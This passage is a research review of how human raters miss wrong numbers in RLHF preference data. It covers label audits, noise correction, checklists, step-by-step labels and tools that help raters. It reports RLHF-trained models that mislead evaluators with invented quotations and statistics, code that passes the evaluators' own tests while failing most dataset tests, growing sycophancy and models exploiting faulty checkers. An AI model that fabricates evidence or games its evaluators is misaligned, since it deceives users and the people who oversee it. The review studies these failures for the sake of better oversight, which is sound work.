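The model relies on five assumptions, none of which is quite true: a check always finds the error, all raters have the same *q*, they judge independently, those who don't check always follow tone, and a rater who knows which number is right will choose that answer whatever its other merits.

Raters can miss an error even when they check. If a rater checks 60% of the time, catches the error in 80% of those checks and otherwise follows tone, the correct answer wins only 48% of the time. The chance of catching an error also depends on its type, so the same raters' labels might reward correct multiplication and penalise correct modelling.

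The correct answer does better under other assumptions. If raters who don't check choose at random, it wins with probability (1 + *q*)/2, which is never below one half. The wrong answer can win more often only if something pulls the raters who don't check towards it. Tone doesn't always do that, because for some models, such as GPT-4o in English, strongly worded answers were wrong less often than others.

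Votes on mathematical answers give a rough idea of where real raters fall. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of public leaderboards that rank language models by people's votes, used two language models to judge which answers to mathematical prompts were correct. In 23% of cases only one answer was right, and people chose it 74% of the time. Some of the other 26% may be ties, and the judging models can make mistakes. If tone was unrelated to correctness in these pairs, then (1 + *q*)/2 = 0.74, and *q* is 0.48. The correct answer would then win slightly less than half the time when the wrong one sounded more assured. But voters who guessed when they hadn't checked would also produce 74% overall. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to report the win rate separately for pairs in which the wrong answer sounds more assured.

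### Training that raised the miss rate

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on imperfect ratings makes its wrong answers harder for people to catch. They used two tasks, neither of them numerical. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (roughly, words and parts of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem.

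For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in two separate runs. One run used a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model based on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot, people usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Passing those tests correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

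The evaluators were better prepared than most crowdworkers. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a trial. The 10 programming evaluators, chosen from 20 hires, were students of computer science or electronic engineering. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned $3 for a correct reading verdict and up to $9 for a correct programming verdict, and less for wrong ones. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

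| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, Arena reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Miss rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after the models were trained, although hardly more of the answers were correct. Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the rise in misses. The evaluators didn't try less hard either. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both models, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540).

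In their abstract, Wen and colleagues write that the miss rate for reading rose "by 24.1%". The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, which is an increase of 24.1 percentage points, or 59% relative to the starting rate. A reader who took the 24.1% as a relative increase would calculate a new miss rate of 51% instead of 65%.

One of the reading answers shows how invented numbers can persuade a rater. On a question about moving funds to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong choice with made-up quotations full of statistics. The evaluator agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". According to one quotation, open access would raise Australia's GDP by $25.8 million a year, or 0.03%. Those figures imply an economy of $86 billion, but Australia's was about $1 trillion in 2008, the year given in the quotation. A rater who knew roughly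 how large a rich country's economy is could have rejected the claim with a calculator, without opening the passage.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but more likely to pass the tests evaluators wrote themselves. In one case, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests but passed every test the evaluator tried.

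When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for answers known to be correct, accuracy improved and the miss rate rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than the training method itself, caused most of the harm.

### Whether ordinary training has this effect

The strongest criticism concerns how Wen and colleagues trained their models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages to a few hundred tokens. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could gain reward only by sounding persuasive.

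Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the Arena reward model, full passages for both models, a newer version of Llama and room for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original pattern depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the run with the task-specific reward model. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had also lost text, and that a limit on program length might have favoured dense code.

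Wen's team replied to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*. They said that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. But the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary practice and mentioned neither feature, so Chandna and colleagues make the stronger case about how typical the training was.

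The criticism leaves the human results largely intact, because real evaluators with the passage in front of them did approve more wrong answers after this training. It is still uncertain how often commercial training has the same effect, but Chandna and colleagues agree that the risk is plausible. A reward model without the passage is like a rater whose *q* is zero. The same problem can occur with any number that has to be looked up, such as the true tariff in the heater question.

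Two other studies are consistent with Wen and colleagues' findings, though neither isolates wrong numbers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of a model's answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. RLHF also made misleading language more common on a test set called Marketplace, including unverified claims and statements that are true but deceptive. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out mathematical conditions under which biased preference data skew the reward and shift the trained model towards agreeing with the user.

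### How many labels are wrong in public datasets

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 160,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, is often audited. Estimates of how much of it is faulty range from 15% to over 40%, largely because the auditors count different things.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for contradictions between similar pairs, and it found a fault in 14.9% of 1,490 randomly chosen pairs. In a smaller audit of the dataset's test portion, they used models from three companies as judges, and all three gave the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs. The share of labels judged faulty therefore depends a good deal on the model used.

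Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) report a higher figure in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*. They compared each human label with the scores of eight leading reward models, and for 25.8% of the labels no more than three of the models agreed. But many of these pairs are matters of taste. Three people re-examined a sample of the 7.1% of labels that no reward model agreed with. Among the cases where they also rejected the original label, the researchers attributed 64% to plain human error. In one, the user had asked for date ideas other than board games, and the original rater preferred an answer that suggested board games again. Plain errors in this group make up less than 5% of the dataset, though the pairs with partial agreement must contain others.

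Reward models can inherit errors from their training labels. Yeh and colleagues note that developers often train them on the UltraFeedback dataset. Wu reports that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months, and that correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

The highest estimate comes from *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024), in which people read 50 question-and-answer examples from HH-RLHF and found that over 40% of the preferred answers were factually incorrect. The share of wrong labels may be lower, because the rejected answers may have been just as bad. But even when a rater correctly picks the better of two wrong answers, the reward model trains on an example in which a wrong answer is preferred.

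Mathematics has had less attention. PRM800K is a large dataset of human judgments on individual steps in solutions to math problems, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of its labels are wrong. That rate is high given that every step is written out. Song and colleagues say that extending their method to mathematics and code remains an open problem. They also audited HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, and found that some top-rated responses had wrong calendar dates or invented citations. None of these audits counts wrong numbers or units separately.

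Public votes have similar faults. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's developers had experts judge 160 comparisons that the public had voted on. Voters agreed with an expert 73% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The developers attributed most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

### How much label noise reward models tolerate

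Training labels can contain many random errors with little effect on a reward model's accuracy, the usual test. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the model prefers the same answer as the human rater. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF after randomly flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for the small model and 33% for the large one. With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who monitors accuracy would probably not notice the errors.

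Which labels are wrong matters more than how many. Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest reward gaps or those with the smallest. Reversing the large-gap pairs left the reward largely intact, but reversing the small-gap pairs nearly destroyed it. It also changed which answer the small model ranked higher in 40% of pairs, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random (44%). Missed wrong numbers could do similar damage, because two answers that differ only in one figure look almost the same to a rater who doesn't check.

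When Wu flipped half the labels at random, so that they carried no information, the reward model still tended to score longer answers higher, and more strongly than the model trained on unflipped labels. Using the model trained on half-flipped labels to choose the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers gave no real improvement over choosing at random, although the chosen answers' scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew. These experiments understate the total error, because the data with "0%" flipped already contained the faults that auditors have found in HH-RLHF.

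Experiments with automatic checkers in place of human raters show the same contrast between random and systematic error. When a checker judges single answers and its mistakes are random, Gupta and Joshi explain, the training signal shrinks by a factor

*J* = 1 − miss rate − false alarm rate.

A checker with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10% has a *J* of 0.5, so the model learns about half as fast as it would with a perfect checker. In one experiment on mathematics problems, a model reached 72% accuracy when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and 76% when they flipped none. Another model collapsed with 30% flipped, so tolerance varies. In an experiment on code, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones at the same *J*.

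Systematic errors can do far more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic tasks in which a faulty checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a controlled study of such errors, concludes that neither the overall error rate nor *J* reliably predicts the damage. A human rater who favours assured answers is less predictable than a checker with a fixed rule, so the effect on a model should be weaker, but it works in the same direction.

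Some reward models are poor at telling correct calculations from wrong ones. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) describes one that scored many correct answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems below incorrect ones. Raters' missed errors may not be the cause, since a small or badly trained reward model could have the same fault.

### Correcting for unreliable raters

If labels flip at random at a known rate, a developer can remove the effect mathematically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Let *L* be the training loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) when the label is as recorded, *L*′ the loss with the label reversed, and ε the share of labels that flip. The corrected loss is

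((1 − ε)*L* − ε*L*′) / (1 − 2ε).

On average, the effects of the flipped labels cancel out, so the loss is the same as it would be with error-free labels. The formula divides by zero at ε = 0.5, where labels are wrong half the time and so carry no information about which answer is better. The same guide says that ε is between 0.05 and 0.2 in most real datasets.

The correction can make the data less accurate when raters' errors depend on tone. In the earlier example, 30% of labels were wrong overall, but 60% were wrong in pairs where the wrong answer was the assured one. Correcting a win rate *p* for random flips at error rate ε gives (*p* − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With ε set to 0.3, the correct answer's win rate in those pairs falls from 40% to 25%, when it should rise. A developer could use different error rates for different kinds of pair, but would have to estimate them first. *Optimal Transport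 for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes such estimates as fragile because the pattern of errors is hard to identify from the data.

Another approach is to model each rater's reliability. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's choices are likely to match what the rater values, given their knowledge and judgement. A simple version multiplies the model's reward gap by a number for each rater, close to zero for someone who guesses and large for someone who is nearly always right. In the workshop paper's test, its adjustment produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy.

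A single reliability number per rater is too crude for the heater answers, though, because an electrician might be reliable on the thermostat but careless with multiplication. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman argue that the reliability of human feedback in general depends both on the person and on how much that person knows about the relevant part of the task.

Estimating raters' reliability also requires some questions with known answers. Without them, a developer can only look at how often raters agree. Suppose two raters always prefer the more confident-sounding answer and a third always checks the numbers. The first two agree on every pair, while the third disagrees with them whenever the more confident-sounding answer is wrong. A method that relies on agreement would give the least weight to the only rater who checks.

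Asking raters to explain their choices may not expose the problem either. Wu had 50 people choose between AI answers. In 200 trials, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

Filtering has a similar weakness, since auditors usually flag a label because a model disagrees with it. They then reverse or delete the label, which tends to improve results. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) treats most labels as wrong in the 10% of pairs where reward models most favour the rejected answer, and reports that flipping them reduces the harm. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries, and models trained on the altered labels did better. With GPT-4 as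 the judge, answers from a model trained on Yeh and colleagues' cleaned version of HH-RLHF won or tied 77% of the time against those from a model trained on the original. Song and colleagues found a smaller effect, with repairs raising a model's agreement with held-out human labels from 68.5% to 69.0%.

None of these gains is specific to numbers, and filtering with a reward model that gives assured answers higher scores could make the data worse. With the rewards calculated earlier, the assured answer of 620 kWh scores 0.36 higher than the correct answer of 720 kWh. A filter based on that reward model would flag the labels from raters who did the multiplication and chose 720. If the judge used to evaluate the model trained on the filtered data also favors assured answers, its scores will show an improvement.

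A fairly small set of pairs with known answers would reveal both problems. If the three raters above judged 20 pairs in which the assured answer is known to be wrong, the one who checks would get all 20 right and the other two would get none. The result applies only to the kinds of error in the set, so if all 20 pairs contain arithmetic slips, the developer will learn which raters use a calculator but not which would think of the thermostat.

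## Checklists and step-by-step rating

Besides finding out which raters check numbers, researchers can reduce missed errors by changing the form that every rater fills in. On the usual form, raters only say which of two answers is better, which they can do without looking at any numbers. Researchers have split this judgement into smaller ones in three ways.

One method is to have raters score accuracy separately from qualities such as helpfulness and language. For the heater question, a rater could then give the tidy but wrong answer of 620 kWh a high mark for layout and a low one for accuracy. This should stop good layout from making up for a wrong number. But a rater who hasn't noticed the wrong number will give high marks for both.

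A checklist, or rubric, is a list of yes-or-no questions. An item might be "Does the answer give a cost in dollars?" or "Is the energy use 720 kWh?" Only the second tells the rater what the right number is. A checklist should stop raters from forgetting a requirement, but it doesn't help with anything its writer left out.

Raters can also judge each step of a calculation separately, first 3 × 8 × 30 = 620 and then 620 × $0.15 = $93. They then have to look at the line with the error, and the developer learns where it is. Thomson and Reiter's form, on which raters marked errors anywhere in a text, has the same advantage. But raters don't judge a step that the answer omits. Golovneva and colleagues list missing steps separately from arithmetic errors, and the thermostat counts as a missing step.

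### Separate scores for accuracy and style

Wu and Aji tested separate scores on the answers in which they had planted errors. They asked crowdworkers, degree holders and GPT-4 to compare the answers on accuracy, helpfulness and language instead of giving one overall verdict. These are some of the Elo ratings for accuracy:

| Answer | Crowd | Degree holders | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1056 | 1180 | 1200 |
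| Long, one minor error | 1026 | 1090 | 1120 |
| Long, several minor errors | 1036 | 1044 | 993 |
| Short, correct | 963 | 1040 | 1158 |

The crowd workers still rated long answers with several minor errors as more accurate than short answers with none. They gave short answers with several major errors an Elo rating of 955 for accuracy, only 8 points below short correct answers. With that gap, the Elo formula predicts that an answer with major errors would score 49% against a correct one, so workers asked specifically about accuracy could hardly tell the two apart.

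The same formula shows how much the new form changed. The next table compares the expected score of a long answer with several minor errors to that of a short correct answer.

| Judge | One overall verdict | Accuracy judged separately |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 59% | 60% |
| Degree holders | 49% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 28% |

Only GPT-4's ratings clearly changed. Degree holders became somewhat stricter about a single minor error, and the expected score of a long answer with such an error against its correct version fell from 46% to 37%. However, the sample of degree holders was small enough that this drop could be due to chance.

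GPT-4 probably improved because it had already noticed many of the errors. Wu and Aji read its explanations for the overall verdicts and found that it sometimes preferred a long answer with major errors even after detecting them. A separate accuracy score stopped it from letting an answer's detail make up for those errors. Crowdworkers who had not checked the facts had no known errors to weigh against detail, and the form gave them neither the knowledge nor the time to check.

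The comparison is slightly unfair to the human raters because they judged all three qualities on one form, while GPT-4 judged each in a separate query. Hosking and colleagues found that raters have trouble keeping such criteria apart. The result also concerns factual errors in general, not wrong numbers specifically.

Even a good accuracy score helps only if the developer uses it. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored each answer for correctness, helpfulness and three other qualities before choosing between two answers. A reward model trained on all five scores got 92.4 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, while one trained on helpfulness alone got 93.0. A developer who chooses the higher-scoring method will discard the correctness scores and rely on raters to have considered wrong numbers when scoring helpfulness.

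### A verdict on each step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built PRM800K, the best-known set of step labels. By one estimate, about 20% of the labels are wrong. A model based on GPT-4 wrote 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and people labelled about 800,000 steps in them. They marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step.

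Lightman and colleagues thank the data company Scale and "the many data-labelers" in their acknowledgements, but don't describe the labellers' mathematical training. To qualify, labellers had to label 30 solutions in which researchers had already marked the wrong steps, and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The main phase had ten rounds, each with 10 to 20 more test problems mixed in. Lightman and colleagues removed labellers whose work got too much worse and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

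The researchers did not publish how often two labellers disagreed. The closest available figure is the pass mark, which allowed someone to disagree with the researchers on a quarter of the test and still pass. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) offers indirect evidence from an earlier and much smaller project on school mathematics, in which a fifth of the solutions had two labellers. That project's researchers removed the work of labellers who often disagreed with others, along with problems that labellers found ambiguous, and lost about 20% of their data.

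OpenAI's labellers could also see the correct final answer, which ordinary raters can't. In the main phase, 87% of the solutions ended in a wrong answer, so the labellers usually knew there was an error before they started looking for it. A rater who knew the heater costs $108 would search the $93 answer much more carefully than one who didn't.

Lightman and colleagues used the step labels to train a reward model that scores each step, and compared it with one trained only on whether final answers were right. Each model chose the best of 100 solutions to each question from recent science and mathematics exams. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the other model. The two training sets differed in other ways, but step labels also did better in a controlled comparison that used labels from a large model. These results don't show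 that people catch more errors when they judge step by step, because no group of labellers judged the same solutions whole.

A step can also look right when it is wrong. In one of the problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The model's solution counts 5 × 6 = 30 possible outcomes and 5 favourable ones, one per colour, and gives the answer 1/6. But after Alice's move Bob has two balls of the colour she moved, and returning either one makes the contents match, so there are 10 favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3. The reward model accepted the wrong count, as would a person who checked only the division.

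Judging many steps also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a rater wrongly rejects a correct step with probability *f*, and does so independently each time, the chance of rejecting a correct solution with *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With *f* at 2% and ten steps, this is 18%. Lightman and colleagues' reward model has a similar weakness. They say it is slightly biased against longer solutions because it multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct.

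Researchers have since replaced much of this human labelling, partly because of its cost. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that the cost is even higher in fields such as law and medicine than in mathematics. One substitute is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the known final answer. *SCAN* (2025) reports that such labels are still much less effective for training than human ones, because the model makes mistakes as it finishes the solution. The model can also correct earlier mistakes. If it changes "620 kWh" back to 720, the wrong step gets a good score. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to correct for such overestimates.

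Another substitute is a language model that labels the steps directly while people audit a sample. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a project on answering questions by searching, a hand check of 50 solutions agreed with 84% of the model's step labels. For mathematical proofs, *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, so it needs no human step labels.

### Checklists and agreement among human raters

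Raters usually give more similar scores when they answer smaller questions. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of judging whether 120 long summaries were faithful to their sources. Three people either scored each summary as a whole or gave a yes-or-no verdict on every clause, and the researchers averaged those verdicts into a score. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters averaged 14.0 points for whole summaries and 7.8 for the clause-by-clause method.

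Some of that gain comes from averaging. If two raters each reject two of the twenty clauses in a summary, both give it 90 points, even if they reject completely different clauses. Whole-summary and clause-by-clause scores also put the systems in the same order. Krishna and colleagues considered having raters judge every name and number separately, which would be more useful for catching wrong figures, but decided it would cost too much.

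Raters can agree well on one yes-or-no item and poorly on another. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters marked students' answers to economics tasks. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.680 on a yes-or-no item about form but only 0.173 on one about subject content. If checking numbers is like judging content, raters will agree far more on whether an answer gives a cost in dollars than on whether that cost is right.

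Agreement can be much higher when the checklist contains the facts. For *Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco et al., 2022), a clinician listened to recordings of 20 medical consultations and listed every fact discussed. Three other clinicians used these lists to judge computer-written notes. Their agreement on the number of incorrect statements was 0.726, compared with 0.541 in an earlier study whose raters had the recordings instead. The studies used different data and different numbers of raters, so the checklist may not account for the whole difference.

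A shared list can also make everyone miss the same error. In a pilot, two clinicians made lists for the same ten consultations, and about 22% of the facts on one clinician's lists were missing from the other's. Raters using the second clinician's lists would have had nothing to check those facts against.

Developers can raise agreement by discarding disputed labels, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3, without changing how anyone rates. The same filtering raised agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference from 0.489 to 0.843, and dropping pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878.

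### Checklists and accuracy among human raters

Studies of accuracy are much rarer. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two experienced raters judged 100 pairs of answers twice, once with checklists written by people and once with checklists written by Google's Gemini. They chose the better answer 92.0% of the time with the human checklists and 61.0% with Gemini's, when guessing would give 50%. The quality of the checklist evidently matters a great deal. But the raters never judged the pairs without a checklist, so we don't know whether the human checklists helped them, Gemini's misled them, or both.

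An answer can pass a checklist even though it uses an invented number. In one of the pairs, a user asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. One answer asked for the rate, while the other assumed 3% and calculated a result. The model-written checklist covered only whether the calculation was correct, so it favoured the second answer. The first question on the human-written checklist was whether the answer identified the missing rate. The heater answer would pose the same problem if the user had given no tariff and the model had supplied $0.15.

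Hospitals have more experience with checklists, though preparing drugs is only loosely comparable to rating answers. *Elaboration and Validation of the Medication Prescription Safety Checklist* describes a before-and-after study on two children's wards in London. Technical errors in prescriptions fell from 10.8% to 7.3% after the wards introduced a checklist, while clinical errors did not change significantly (4.7% before, 5.5% after). One would expect this if a checklist reminds people to fill in a missing entry but doesn't teach them which drug or dose is right.

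Staff may also skip the list, or go through it and still miss the error. In the *Opioid Room of Horrors* simulation, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check, and only 48% checked the dose. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff could have caught when they double-checked the drug. They caught none, although in 14 cases the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

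### Checklists for model judges

Checklists have helped more when language models act as judges. On all 1,147 answer pairs in RubricBench, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better answer 38.8% of the time without a checklist, 57.8% with one it wrote itself and 84.9% with one written by humans. Its score without a checklist was below chance because Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Six other models also did far better with human checklists than with their own.

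Cook and colleagues (2024) developed TICK, a method in which a model writes a checklist for each prompt and then applies it. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cook's team found this brought model judges closer to human ones. In Zhang and colleagues' harder test, TICK raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy only from 40.2% to 45.2%. Its checklists contained about a quarter of the requirements that people had written down.

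Furuhashi and colleagues examined when model-written checklists help, using six kinds of checklist with eight judges. They used a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts on the same answers were inconsistent. This selective use made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of checklist and judge when judges chose between two answers, but in none when they scored single answers.

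Models, too, can agree more with one another without becoming more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the rubric items on which five model judges disagreed most. On the news summaries in SummEval, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) describes a revision that did bring models closer to human raters. The researchers looked for items on which models disagreed with people, which gave them evidence of where the models were going wrong. Han and Kim's method used only the models' disagreements with one another, which can't reveal an error that all of them make.

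### A checklist for the heater answer

The following checklist is an illustration, and no study has tested it. For every number in the answer, the rater would:

1. write down the number, its unit and where it came from (the prompt, a calculation or the model);
2. recompute each calculated number from the figures in the prompt, including the units;
3. compare the result with something of known size, such as an ordinary electricity bill.

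For the correct answer, the rater would write down 3 kW, 8 hours, 30 days and $0.15 per kWh, all from the prompt, then recompute 720 kWh and $108. The table shows what happens with the five errors.

| Error | What the rater finds | Does the error survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip: 620 kWh | 3 × 8 × 30 = 720 | No |
| Unit slip: 720 kW | Kilowatts times hours gives kilowatt-hours | Only if the rater ignores the units |
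| Scale slip: $1.08 | The prompt says $0.15, not 0.15 cents | No |
| Source error: $108 instead of $180 | The tariff came from the prompt, or from the model | Yes, if it came from the prompt |
| Modelling error: $108 instead of $54 | Every number and calculation is in order | Yes |

Writing down where the tariff came from helps most when the model supplied it, because the rater can see that nothing in the prompt supports it. The rater still has to look up the true tariff. If the user typed an outdated tariff, the rater writes "prompt" as the source and has no reason to suspect the number.

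Comparing the result with an ordinary bill gives the rater a second chance to catch the scale error, but $54, $93, $108 and $180 are all believable amounts for a bill.

Having raters write down the figures is slower than having them tick boxes, but it makes skipped items visible. It doesn't remind raters that a thermostat may switch the heater off for part of the time. A developer could add the question "Does the heater draw full power for all 8 hours?", which most raters could understand and many could answer, but someone who knows about heaters would have to write it first. Savkov and colleagues' clinicians needed about an hour to list the facts of one ten-minute consultation, and each list applied only to that consultation. The thermostat question would apply to almost any answer about heating costs, so an expert could write it once for raters to use on thousands of answers.

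## Calculators, search and AI critics as aids to raters

A rater following a checklist may still have to recompute 3 × 8 × 30 or look up a tariff. Developers can make this work easier with a calculator, a search engine or a second AI model that points out possible mistakes. They can also make the answer easier to check by changing its layout or training the model to write more clearly. All these aids leave the verdict to a person, unlike model judges that run the tools themselves.

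### Calculators, and deciding when to use one

A calculator can help raters catch arithmetic errors, and also errors of scale if they start from the prompt. But a rater who only repeats the answer's working may be reassured by the result and approve a wrong number they had doubted. None of the studies cited here gave calculators to some raters and not others, so it is hard to say how much calculators raise the hit rate.

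A calculator helps only with sums that the rater decides to check, and people seem more likely to check results that look odd. Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested this on applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. The applicants did a coding task in which a simple mistake led to either an expected or an unexpected result, assigned at random. They were almost 20% more likely to find the mistake when the result was unexpected. They were checking their own code, not rating an AI answer, but if raters behave the same way, they will check $1.08 more often than $93, although a calculator would show that both are wrong.

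### Comparisons that make a size familiar

A number only looks odd to someone who has a rough idea of what it should be. In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) tested a way to give readers that idea. They crowdsourced short sentences that put numbers from news articles in perspective with a ratio, a rank or a change of unit. In three randomised online experiments with over 3,200 participants, these sentences substantially improved people's ability to remember numbers they had read, estimate numbers they had not read, and detect errors in numbers that had been altered.

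This is one of the few experiments on wrong numbers, though its participants were reading news, not rating AI answers. The heater example suggests that such comparisons would help raters catch large errors but not small ones. A typical American home uses roughly 900 kWh a month, so 720 kWh is about 80% of a home's use and 620 kWh about 70%. Both sound possible, so the comparison doesn't expose the arithmetic slip. If the answer said 720 megawatt-hours, the comparison would be with 800 homes, and most raters would notice. A comparison could also expose the unit slip, since 720 kW is the power of 240 such heaters running at once.

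The comparison has to be correct, though. If the model that wrote "$1.08" also wrote that most people pay this much to run a heater, the rater would have a second false statement supporting the first.

### Source data and web search

Source data help raters catch numbers that an answer has copied or looked up wrongly. The basketball raters who caught about nine in ten wrong numbers had the box score, and Law and colleagues' participants judged statements far better when they could see the code and its output. In both studies, the researchers had already chosen the relevant source. A rater with a search engine has to find one, and may find an outdated page, such as one listing last year's tariff.

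Searching can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. In the second of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could research the claims online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its answers. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even wrong ones, and the guidance gave no overall advantage.

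One possible reason is that most statements in a wrong answer are true. A rater who looks up the heater answer will find many pages confirming that energy is power multiplied by time, and may take them as support for 620 kWh. The study did not focus on numbers, but its findings are a good reason to have raters search for the specific figure in doubt rather than the answer in general.

### Showing the working in a different layout

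Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent experiment to rating numerical answers, reported in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They showed students solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K and asked them to judge whether each was correct and, if not, to name the faulty step. The nine kinds of seeded error included miscalculations, wrong unit conversions, figures miscopied from the problem and missing steps. One problem asked for the area in square feet of a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along one side and 20 along the other. Getting the correct answer, 5 × 10 = 50, requires converting the inches to feet.

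The 125 students had all taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school. Each saw ten solutions, without a time limit. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned each student to one of four layouts, the first of which was ordinary text. The other three had the same content but placed the problem and a summary of its key figures beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour.

| Layout of the solution | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
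|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of linked quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

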